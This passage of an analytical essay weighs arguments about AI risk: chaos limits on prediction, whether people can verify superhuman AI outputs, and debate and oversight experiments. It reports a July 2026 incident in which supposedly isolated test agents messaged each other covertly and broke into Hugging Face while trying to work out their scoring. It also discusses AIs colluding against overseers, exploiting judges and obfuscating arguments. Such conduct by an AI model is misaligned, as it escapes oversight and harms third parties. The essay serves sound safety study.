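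In a 1969 paper, Lorenz proposed a more radical idea, that the forecast horizon would stay finite even as the starting error shrank towards nothing. If so, the formula above is too optimistic. Small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, so an error confined to small eddies grows faster too, and each improvement in measurement extends the horizon by less than the one before. If every halving of the smallest eddy that forecasters can measure added only 60 per cent as much time as the previous halving, then all the halvings together, however many there were, could never add more than two and a half times what the first one added. Many meteorologists now use "the butterfly effect" to mean this stronger limit on prediction.

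Lorenz's model illustrated the idea but was a poor guide to the actual forecast limit because, as he later acknowledged, it left out processes that matter in the atmosphere. Newer simulations put the limit somewhat later. One group estimated in 2019 that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

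Vonich and Hakim, atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, claim that the limit is much later still. They used GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on a detailed reconstruction of past weather. Each day's reconstruction contains errors, so they asked whether a slightly different starting state would have produced a better forecast. They ran GraphCast from the reconstructed state and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. Then they worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the forecast error, made those changes, and repeated the process hundreds of times. They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020.

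The adjusted starting states reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent. All 732 forecasts improved, each by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and still showed some statistically detectable skill at 33. The average adjustment was about as large as the typical error in weather services' estimates of the current state of the atmosphere.

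The method works only in hindsight, because it needs the next month's weather to find the starting state that predicts it. The paper claims only that such starting states exist. Even that is open to doubt, because the procedure could adjust more than ten million numbers and may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than bringing the starting state closer to the true state of the air. The paper tests this by running Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design, from the adjusted states. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent.

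In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the recorded starting state alone and adjusted a small part of GraphCast instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they adjusted only the starting state. An improved forecast is therefore not enough to tell whether the error was in the starting state or in the model. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14. They now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence that the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead.

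Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect, and later found the same in other AI weather models. In a physics-based model, a tiny change to the starting state grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models they tested, small differences grow at the same modest rate however small they are. A month of forecasting skill in such a model would be less impressive if the model left out the process that limits how far ahead weather can be predicted. But Vonich and Hakim suggest in their 2025 paper that errors in small eddies may have little effect on large weather systems, in which case the AI models leave out nothing important.

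Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the missing effect to the training data, which omits small, fast processes. They tested this on a simple mathematical system in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of the same design on records that varied in completeness. The network trained on the complete record developed rapid error growth much like the real system's, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the network trained only on those variables, recorded at long intervals. Errors in that second network grew at about an eighth of the true rate. This slow growth resulted from the network and its training data, so it was a poor guide to how errors grow in the system itself.

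The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while the one that forecasts in one-hour steps shows something like the butterfly effect and stays useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may come from the model's own mistakes accumulating, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often. The experiment with the simple system is better evidence because the researchers knew that system's true equations.

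*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and concluded that they also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence for this is limited. The paper used a single starting date, and at the scale it examined most closely, about 400 km, three of the models started with errors that had little room left to grow. Only the fourth started with errors small enough for a real test, and they did not grow as expected.

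So it remains open whether the limit is nearer two weeks or a month, but the difference does not matter much for the argument about superintelligence. Vonich and Hakim found that, after the first few days, small errors in GraphCast double about once a day. At that rate, data a thousand times as accurate would add about ten days to a forecast, or fewer if Lorenz was right about small eddies. These experiments give no reason to think that any intelligence could forecast a particular storm a year ahead.

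An AI may not need to capture a system's chaos to predict it well. The best AI weather models forecast large weather systems for days without representing the small eddies at all. An AI with a particular purpose may likewise need far less detail than a complete simulation would.

### Predicting a human brain

Many stories about dangerous AI depend on it predicting or manipulating people, so AI Impacts asks whether brains are chaotic. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can be chaotic in some conditions but not others. When they are chaotic, the Lyapunov time (1/λ, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7) is typically less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

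This argument needs a small correction, because the prediction horizon can be many Lyapunov times long. By the formula, a copy accurate to one part in a million would have a horizon of about 14 Lyapunov times. That could be several seconds, which is still far shorter than the days or weeks over which a schemer would want to predict someone.

The step from neurons to behaviour is more doubtful. Someone who is asked her name twice will give the same answer, even though her neurons fire differently each time. AI Impacts accepts that people are clearly predictable in some respects. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at that moment, or the chaos may have stable statistics. AI Impacts adds that people predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because their brains are alike. It compares these rules of thumb to climate records, which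 are more accurate than a detailed simulation of the atmosphere once the forecast goes far enough ahead. Nobody has established whether uncertainty at the scale of atoms regularly changes what a person decides.

AI Impacts draws its main conclusion about manipulation from this. One way to manipulate someone would be to simulate her brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send her the one that worked best. If her brain can't be simulated accurately, this method is impossible, and an image or sentence designed to trigger one precise response in one person's brain is also less likely to work.

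But human manipulators manage without a simulation. A fraudster relies on common weaknesses such as loneliness or greed, watches how the victim reacts, and changes the story if it isn't working. He can also fail with most people and still succeed overall, since a message that fools one person in a hundred is worth sending to a million. AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on persuasion is plausibly fairly low, but this is a guess, because it had not done what it calls an obvious check, which is to look at the most effective brainwashing that people have managed to do to each other.

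AI Impacts also draws a conclusion about whether people can build AGI at all. Some researchers have treated an emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, as an upper bound on how hard AGI could be, since a good enough copy could do whatever the brain does. Estimates of the computing power this would take range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail the copy needs. If chaos carries uncertainty all the way up from atoms, there may be no level of detail at which one can safely stop. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2023 nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm. (AI Impacts attributes this partly to a lack of funding.)

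This is a good reason to doubt that a copy of a particular person would keep making the same choices, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI is possible. A weather model cannot predict next year's storms, but it can simulate realistic ones. Similarly, a machine could think as well as a person without duplicating anyone's thoughts. AGI also does not have to come from copying a brain.

### Which arguments about AI this weakens

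Chaos most undermines stories in which an AI wins through a long chain of particular events, such as a casual remark that eventually leads to human extinction. AI Impacts calls these stories ridiculous, but adds that few people's worries depend on them. It is also sceptical of some stranger scenarios that need a near-perfect model of a person. In one, an AI threatens to create and torture thousands of simulated copies of its victim, who cannot tell whether he is one of them. Another is acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another. AI Impacts thinks chaos rules out some of these trades, but not those that need only a rough model of the other agent.

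The more important argument AI Impacts considers is about headroom, meaning how far a superintelligence could surpass us. In 2022 Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and everyone relies on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds the idea interesting but thinks the conclusion is probably false, because chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence without removing it, and people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

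It also qualifies its claim about headroom. It is hard to prove that a complicated real system is chaotic, and even if one is, an engineer may be able to remove the chaos, make it irrelevant, or sometimes control which pattern the system follows. AI Impacts therefore expects fewer systems to be truly unpredictable than to be chaotic. Chaos also does not affect any advantages an AI may have in mathematics, programming or machine design, or plans that do not depend on how chaotic events turn out, such as destroying a building with a bomb, which works however the air molecules are moving.

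The formula also shows that if an AI's starting error is smaller than its overseers' error, its horizon is longer by ln(their error / its error)/λ. On the pinball table, suppose the overseers measure to 0.01 mm and the AI to the width of an atom. Both can predict where the ball will go for the first four collisions. From the fifth to the eleventh, only the AI can, so it could choose a shot for a result that its overseers cannot foresee. After the eleventh, neither can predict the ball's path. Chaos therefore limits how far ahead the AI can exploit its advantage, but within that limit Yudkowsky's opacity argument is as strong as before.

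An AI may also try to make the world more predictable. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce chaos, because planning is easier in a predictable world. It compares this with James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. AI Impacts is unsure what practical conclusion to draw. But if a superintelligence did respond to the limits of prediction by simplifying its surroundings, those limits should give people little reassurance.

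### If the AI cannot foresee its own effects

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, agrees with Yudkowsky that people cannot foresee an AGI's effects on the world. He argues that the AGI cannot foresee them well enough either, so it could not keep them safe for people even if that were its goal.

He argues that, to stay safe, the AI has to detect its effects on the world, predict where they lead, compare the result with its aims, and correct any difference. Its sensors and processors are a tiny part of the world they act on, so they miss most of what happens. Some of the effects they miss will enter chaotic systems and grow. In his view, adding hardware does not solve the problem, because every new component has side effects of its own and interacts with all the others.

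Ellen's second argument is about selection. An AGI that lasts has to maintain and replace its parts. Parts whose side effects happen to help produce more such parts will become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Machines can work in temperatures, pressures and chemical conditions that would kill people, and making them requires such conditions. He expects the environment to drift towards what machines need until humans cannot live in it. He mentions an estimate by his mentor, Forrest Landry, that this would take less than 500 years.

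The first argument does not support so strong a conclusion. An AI can fail to track nearly all of its effects and still prevent the few that would kill people, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking air molecules. Chaos also doesn't tend to make things worse. A butterfly may change which day a storm arrives without making the climate stormier. To show that unpredictable effects would be lethal, Ellen needs something that pushes them in a harmful direction, and only his argument about selection provides it.

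That argument also has a gap. One critic replied that an AI which really cared about people would foresee this drift and design its machines to prevent it. Ellen answers that this assumes the kind of control he thinks is impossible, since any system for catching errors would also miss some effects and would itself be subject to selection. But missing some effects is harmless if the system catches the dangerous ones in time, and a change in the whole planet's temperature or atmosphere over centuries would be among the easiest to notice. Ellen accepts that what matters is whether an AI could have at least as much control as it would need, but he has not shown how much it could have or how much it would need.

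## The case that people can check what matters

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's list. He states most of his agreements and disagreements without argument. In disagreement 19, he takes Yudkowsky to be claiming that people could not verify a pivotal act that an AI proposed, such as a contribution to alignment research. Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it conflicts with practical experience in research and development, where he says verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

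Generation means finding a solution, and verification means checking whether a proposed solution is good. A laboratory may need ten years to find a better battery, but a competent engineer can measure in a day how much charge it holds. Learning whether it catches fire in its fifth year takes longer, and much of the dispute is about properties like this. If Christiano is right, people who do not know the fact a plan depends on could still judge the plan after reading and testing it.

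Two of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky would make checking easier if he is right. He rejects the idea of a pivotal act, because AI could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. People would then have to check many modest outputs, none of which would have to save the world by itself. He also doubts that early AIs will understand much that people do not. They may know roughly what human scientists know and outperform them by being fast and cheap, so their overseers would know most of the relevant facts. He considers this very unclear, and mainly objects to Yudkowsky's confidence that it is false.

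*My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, another reply to the list, gives a more general reason to expect judging to be easier than doing. Young children know what they want, and notice when they haven't got it, long before they can bring it about. Adults criticise outcomes far more often than they achieve them. Both observations are true, but they concern outcomes that people can see or have had described to them, and people can't see the outcome of a design or a plan by looking at it.

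Christiano does not rely heavily on easy verification. He writes that disagreement 19, like most of the others, is not part of his central hopes for alignment, and that his research concerns cases where almost everything goes wrong. In a footnote he lists ten difficulties that his research group had discussed, two of them close to item 29. The first is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on in ways so unfamiliar that nobody could recognise the tampering, even after studying the proposed action for a very long time. The second is that some bad actions might have no consequences that people could recognise for many years, by which time the world might be too complex for them to judge. He therefore accepts that human checking has limits, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether people reach them before AI has done a great deal of useful alignment research.

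The eight DeepMind researchers who gave anonymous opinions on the list in August 2022 were divided in a similar way. Item 28, on the AI's large space of options, was among the items they agreed with most, and item 30 was among the most controversial. Item 29 was in neither group, but both researchers who commented on it mostly or fully agreed. Both who commented on item 30 disagreed, one because verification is easier than generation and the other because they rejected the framing in terms of pivotal acts. One can consistently accept item 29 and reject item 30, because people may be unable to judge powerful outputs in general but still able to judge enough of the useful ones.

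The votes are a rough guide to opinion. The team found that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered, and it regretted not asking them to score agreement and importance separately. About a year later, the survey's organiser had not asked the team again, but expected that the results still held or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement.

Lawsen holds that good plans never required people to foresee every option. He agrees with Yudkowsky's item 30 only subject to his doubts about pivotal acts, and adds that this might amount to disagreeing. He also thinks many of Yudkowsky's objections are to plans for inspecting a finished AI. He says people could instead intervene during training, when they would be up against a training algorithm and not yet a superintelligent opponent, but that they are nowhere near good enough at this yet.

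### Refrigerators and air conditioners

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the belief in easy verification comes from a biased sample of problems. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. In school timetabling, for example, anyone can check that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, but finding one that works for the whole school can be very hard. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

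Wentworth points out that a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. NP therefore shows only that verification is easier than generation among problems with easy verification, a much weaker claim than Christiano's. He thinks most practical problems are outside NP. In one example, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test as a whole before launch. The product fails, and a worker who made one connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether her part was to blame. Christiano expects early AIs to complete large projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, but Wentworth's example shows how a project can fail even if each piece looked fine to its maker.

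Another example is a client who receives a large piece of software from a contractor and wants to know whether it does what he wanted and whether it has security holes. Some programs can prove such things, but he would first have to state exactly what he wants in a formal language, which may take as long as writing the software. Wentworth adds that a good security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

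He also considers the things in his own house, such as his keyboard, chair, desk and refrigerator. He believes that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had not noticed, and that a better version would have been worth the extra cost. For instance, a desk and screen may hold his neck at a bad angle. He adjusts without thinking, and when his neck hurts hours later, he has to work out why. Since buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

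His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, whose faults he and Christiano have debated at length. It cools its hot side with air from the room and blows that air out of the window. Warm outside air then leaks in to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. A second hose would avoid this by bringing in outside air for the hot side. Buyers feel cold air from the front and are satisfied. Yudkowsky's medieval craftsman could not judge an air conditioner because nobody in his time knew the physics, whereas modern buyers could look it up but do not know that they should.

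Wentworth expects the same thing to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI. He thinks the work will be bad in important ways that the people in charge don't know to look for. He puts almost no probability on Christiano being right about verification, but still thinks there is a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most alignment work to AI.

One critic replied to Wentworth that he was attacking the claim that verification is easy, when the actual claim is that it is easier than generation. On this view, a refrigerator's faults matter to the argument only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another critic argued that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the computer scientist's sense, because nobody has defined what would count as the right answer. The difficulty would then come from people's vague wishes,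 and results about NP would support neither side. A third said that when he researched popular products, he mostly discovered clever features he had not appreciated.

Wentworth also had support. A programmer who writes her own code can keep to methods she understands, but when she checks someone else's, she has to follow whatever methods they chose. Generating code can therefore be easier than verifying it. Another participant answered that a good reviewer rejects code she cannot follow or asks for a simpler version. The danger is that she feels sure and is wrong. He thought this was rare with a good reviewer, but admitted that bugs still get through.

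Both sides may be right about their own claims, because checking a plan could take a hundredth of the effort of inventing it and still miss the fault that kills everyone. Item 29 depends on whether the check is good enough, which we cannot determine by comparing the effort of checking with the effort of generating. Wentworth similarly says that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot easily verify it.

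However, his household examples are weak evidence about lethal faults. A chair that hurts someone's back is much harder to notice than one that kills him, and Yudkowsky's standard concerns only deaths on an enormous scale. Few refrigerators kill their owners, partly because engineers and regilators have learned from earlier accidents. This is limited reassurance, because the accidents had to happen first. One participant listed hydrogenated vegetable oil among bad ideas that looked good at first, and noted that such faults can take decades to show. Experience with ordinary products therefore supports Christiano when mistakes are small enough to recover from, but much less when people could not recover from the first serious one.

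Buyers of the air conditioner missed its fault, but they could understand it in a minute once someone who had found it explained it to them. People might be able to check far more if they had a reliable helper to tell them where to look.

### Checking with the help of AI

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described the basic difficulty in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it because they do not understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

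Refusal is a real safeguard, and item 29 doesn't show that it fails. But a company that builds only what it understands may lose to one that builds whatever works. Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, because nobody can risk going slowly while others are going fast.

He proposed making the overseers smarter. In iterated amplification, a person trains a weak AI, uses several copies of it as assistants while training a stronger one, and then repeats the process. The hope is that the person and the assistants together always understand more than the AI in training. The person contributes less with each round, and very little by the time they are training a superintelligence. Wentworth dislikes an idealised version, in which a person splits a question into parts and hands them to AIs that split them further. He argues that if delegation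 usually goes wrong, delegating at every level makes it worse.

In a written discussion in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano explained how a supervising AI might work. A planning AI proposes actions, and a supervising AI helps people evaluate a random sample of them. Training rewards the planner according to those evaluations. Christiano would make the two AIs parts of one model, trained on the same data. If the planner gains a new ability by using a tool, the supervisor gets the results too, and it can rate the plan lower if using the tool seems risky.

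Alfour asked how a supervisor could evaluate complex and dangerous plans when nobody could safely train it on examples of them. Christiano asked in reply why the planner would be able to handle such plans if the supervisor, which had learned from the same data, could not. This is a good answer to the claim that the planner must have information its overseers lack, because whatever the planner has learned is also available somewhere in the model that checks it.

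However, the planner may understand some consequence of a plan while the supervisor does not use that understanding when it answers questions. Christiano said that his research was about exactly this case. He said the scheme could fail mainly because the evaluations are not good enough, or because training produces a model that behaves well only so that it can pursue its own aims later. If training did produce such a model, people would be relying on a supervisor with the same hidden aims as the planner.

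Yudkowsky warns about this kind of arrangement with a story of two AIs that conspire against the humans. Christiano answers that the checking AI does not need a motive to help, because developers can keep searching until they train an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. He also points out that Yudkowsky's argument requires both that the AIs would cooperate and that training them on activities people can verify would not turn them into working checks. His answer is fair, but it assumes that people can tell a compelling objection from one that merely sounds compelling.

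That would be a serious problem if an AI became superhuman at persuading people before it became superhuman at research. Christiano thinks either could come first, but he very weakly expects AIs to be relatively better at research than at manipulation. Developers train AIs mainly for research, give them tools for it and let many of them work together, whereas an AI trying to win an argument often works alone. Researchers can test how well weaker judges cope with stronger advocates today, though such experiments can't establish what a superintelligence would do.

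### Experiments with weaker judges

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, so that if one made a false claim, the other would have a reason to expose it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has completed a whole research project in the social sciences. Even an expert would struggle to evaluate all of it directly, but two AIs could argue about whether it was correct, and the judge might then need to settle only the points they disagreed on.

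Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Consultancy is closer to what Yudkowsky fears, because the judge hears only from the AI whose work is being judged. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three experiments from 2023 and 2024 that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

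The early results for debate were mixed. In 2022, short debates about a long text did not help judges. Debate beat consultancy in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, but some of that gain probably came from the debaters quoting useful passages. In other 2024 experiments, where judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. These experiments are more relevant to item 29, because people have the AI's output in front of them and need help understanding it.

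In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this situation with AI judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Another copy of the strong model acted as a critic, reading the solution and agreeing or disagreeing with it. A weaker model read the arguments and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The researchers scored every verdict using tests for the programs and the right answers to the puzzles. Their score averages a judge's performance on correct solutions and on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

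| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
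| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The critic helped in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three, the judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and hardly ever rejected more of the correct ones. The fourth row is the most encouraging for Christiano, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, yet it judged a much stronger model's answers considerably more accurately when a critic commented on them.

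Elasky and colleagues found that success required a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that failed, the judge checked much less once a critic joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

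The successful critics seem to have made a hard check easier. If a program is wrong, the critic can point to an input that produces a wrong answer, and the judge can work through that one case without understanding the whole program. Some faults in real plans can be shown this way, but others, such as an effect on the ozone layer decades later, have no short demonstration. A critic that knew of such a fault would still have to persuade people by argument.

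In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about these topics, one true and one false. In the main experiment, participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

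The proportion of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028). With a single consultant it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. This is good evidence that an opponent helps, but much weaker evidence that people can rely on the result, because over 40 per cent still chose the false statement, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Part of the improvement may also have come from people who lost confidence in a false belief and guessed, since they would have been right half the time.

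The researchers also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered, and accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. They say the benefit carries over to related questions, but their own test gives p = 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

AI judges did less well. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting but may have reduced Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. This is a reason for caution about any plan in which AIs do most of the checking, though the pattern reversed in more diverse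 groups.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined how well oversight works as the AI gets further ahead. It measured how models of different ability did against each other in four games and fitted curves to the results. It expressed ability in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The paper then considered trusted models supervising stronger ones, which in turn supervise stronger ones still. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, it estimated that this oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding a hidden flaw in code and 9.4 per cent in a wargame. The rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

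These are estimates from a model of simple games, and better methods might do better. A check that works half the time would be useless for approving one plan that could kill everyone, but it could still make honest work the better strategy on average if developers used it to score thousands of small pieces of work during training. Christiano mostly has scoring during training in mind, and Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against using a check to approve a single dangerous plan.

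During training, an AI can learn its judge's habitual mistakes and exploit them. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which training by debate made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained by debate exploited flaws in the scoring less than models trained by a standard method in which an AI gives the feedback. So the experiments have not settled the matter for either side.

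Debate also faces a theoretical objection, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into hundreds of smaller ones so that nobody, not even the honest debater, can find the error. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this. One AI, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and the prover may challenge those estimates. The estimator can therefore express doubt about the whole argument without finding the faulty step. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions, including that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument about a long chain of delicate events in the real world might well break that assumption.

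Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that researchers can already work on overseeing superhuman systems by trial and improvement. He accepts that an AI might behave differently once it became powerful enough to take over. The experiments support him insofar as researchers can now measure when a weak judge benefits from a strong critic. But they provide little evidence about how an AI would behave once it could take over, because the advocates in them had nothing to gain beyond winning an argument.

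### Mathematics

People can check some outputs without forecasting their effects in the world. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a fairly simple program can check that every step follows from the ones before. Readers don't have to trust the author or understand the proof. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

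Christiano's claim is clearly right, at least for formal proofs. A mathematician might need years to find a proof that a computer can check far more quickly. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which is a small version of the problem Wentworth raised about software. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

The manuscripts without formal proofs are more like ordinary research, where experts have to read each argument and can be wrong. An error in a manuscript does little harm while experts are reading it. A new drug or a new kind of AI is different because its quality depends on what it does to people, and someone may suffer if experts are slow to find a mistake.

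Mathematics therefore shows that superhuman ability alone does not make an output opaque, but it does not refute item 29, which is about outputs whose value depends on their consequences. If researchers could turn a large part of the alignment problem into mathematics, much of Yudkowsky's objection would disappear, but they would still have to show that their theorems described the actual machine.

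### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 people had to check something an AI had already done. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

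Investigators could later reconstruct much of what had happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would score them.

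Yudkowsky's supporters can fairly point out that the developers did not foresee this, even though the agents were far from superintelligent. The agents needed no long-term plan to take over, since the goal of better understanding their score was apparently enough.

But the case is only indirect evidence about item 29, because nobody had read the agents' individual actions and approved them. The developers had relied on isolation, which failed. A reviewer who saw a plan to break into another company could have rejected it without needing any unknown science. The problem was more the lack of a timely check than an inability to understand the agents' actions. The records that let METR reconstruct the attack in August might have allowed someone to stop it in July, though reviewing 70,000 messages and about 1,200 agents would probably have required another AI.

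## Whether an unpredictable system can still be steered

No mind can forecast a chaotic system beyond its prediction horizon, but one may still be able to steer the system toward a result it wants. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) argues from a calculation of the ball's path that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. If that is right, the horizon limits what a superintelligence can achieve as well as what it can foresee. If it is wrong, an AI could bring about results that it could never have forecast, and chaos protects people much less than it seems to.

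### Planning around chaos

Heninger's own essay contains some of the best evidence against his conclusion. He expects readers to object that some people play pinball far better than others, and he explains how they do it. A professional catches the ball with a flipper, then aims it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. The ball spends little time in the chaotic parts of the table, so the player rarely has to predict more than one short trip.

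Heninger thinks this supports his view, because good players succeed by avoiding chaos. A commenter under the post thought it refuted him. The calculation is for a ball that nobody touches for twelve bounces, but a player's skill consists largely of touching it. The essay would have drawn the same conclusion about skill if the horizon had been 120 bounces, so the number seems to have little to do with how well anyone can play. The commenter is right about this, although the arithmetic for the untouched ball still holds. AI Impacts accepts part of the point elsewhere, saying that an AI could outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

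Outside the game there are more ways to avoid the problem. Someone who only needs a high score could steer the ball with a magnet or reprogram the machine. A government can reduce hurricane damage without predicting or diverting hurricanes. If it stops subsidising insurance for houses on the coast, fewer houses will be in the way decades later. A capable planner looks for plans like these, in which the unpredictable part makes little difference to the result.

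Some goals can't be reached this way. Planning around the weather doesn't help if the goal is rain on a particular field on a particular afternoon next year. An opponent can also add unpredictability on purpose. Heninger guesses that pinball designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring chaos back into a game that would otherwise be boring. People who distrusted an AI could similarly roll dice to decide when to inspect its computers. The AI could not plan around the dates, though it could still prepare for an inspection at any time.

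### An argument that would also rule out people

In its simplest form, the argument from chaos is that plans need predictions, chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and superintelligence is therefore impossible. Another critic replies that these premises aren't specific to machines, so they would equally imply that human intelligence is impossible. Yet people eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon in the same chaotic world.

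This refutes the simple version of the argument, but Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, claim only that chaos limits how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Human success shows that parts of the world are predictable enough to plan in, but it doesn't show how much more a better planner could do there.

A stronger argument for the critic is that chaos could keep a superintelligence close to the human level only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Human science would then have little left to discover, which hardly anyone believes. Someone defending such a low ceiling on AI ability would also have to show that an AI could not avoid or alter the chaotic systems in its way. This is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is low in general, but it does not establish how high the ceiling is, and many undiscovered regularities may be of no use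 for overpowering people.

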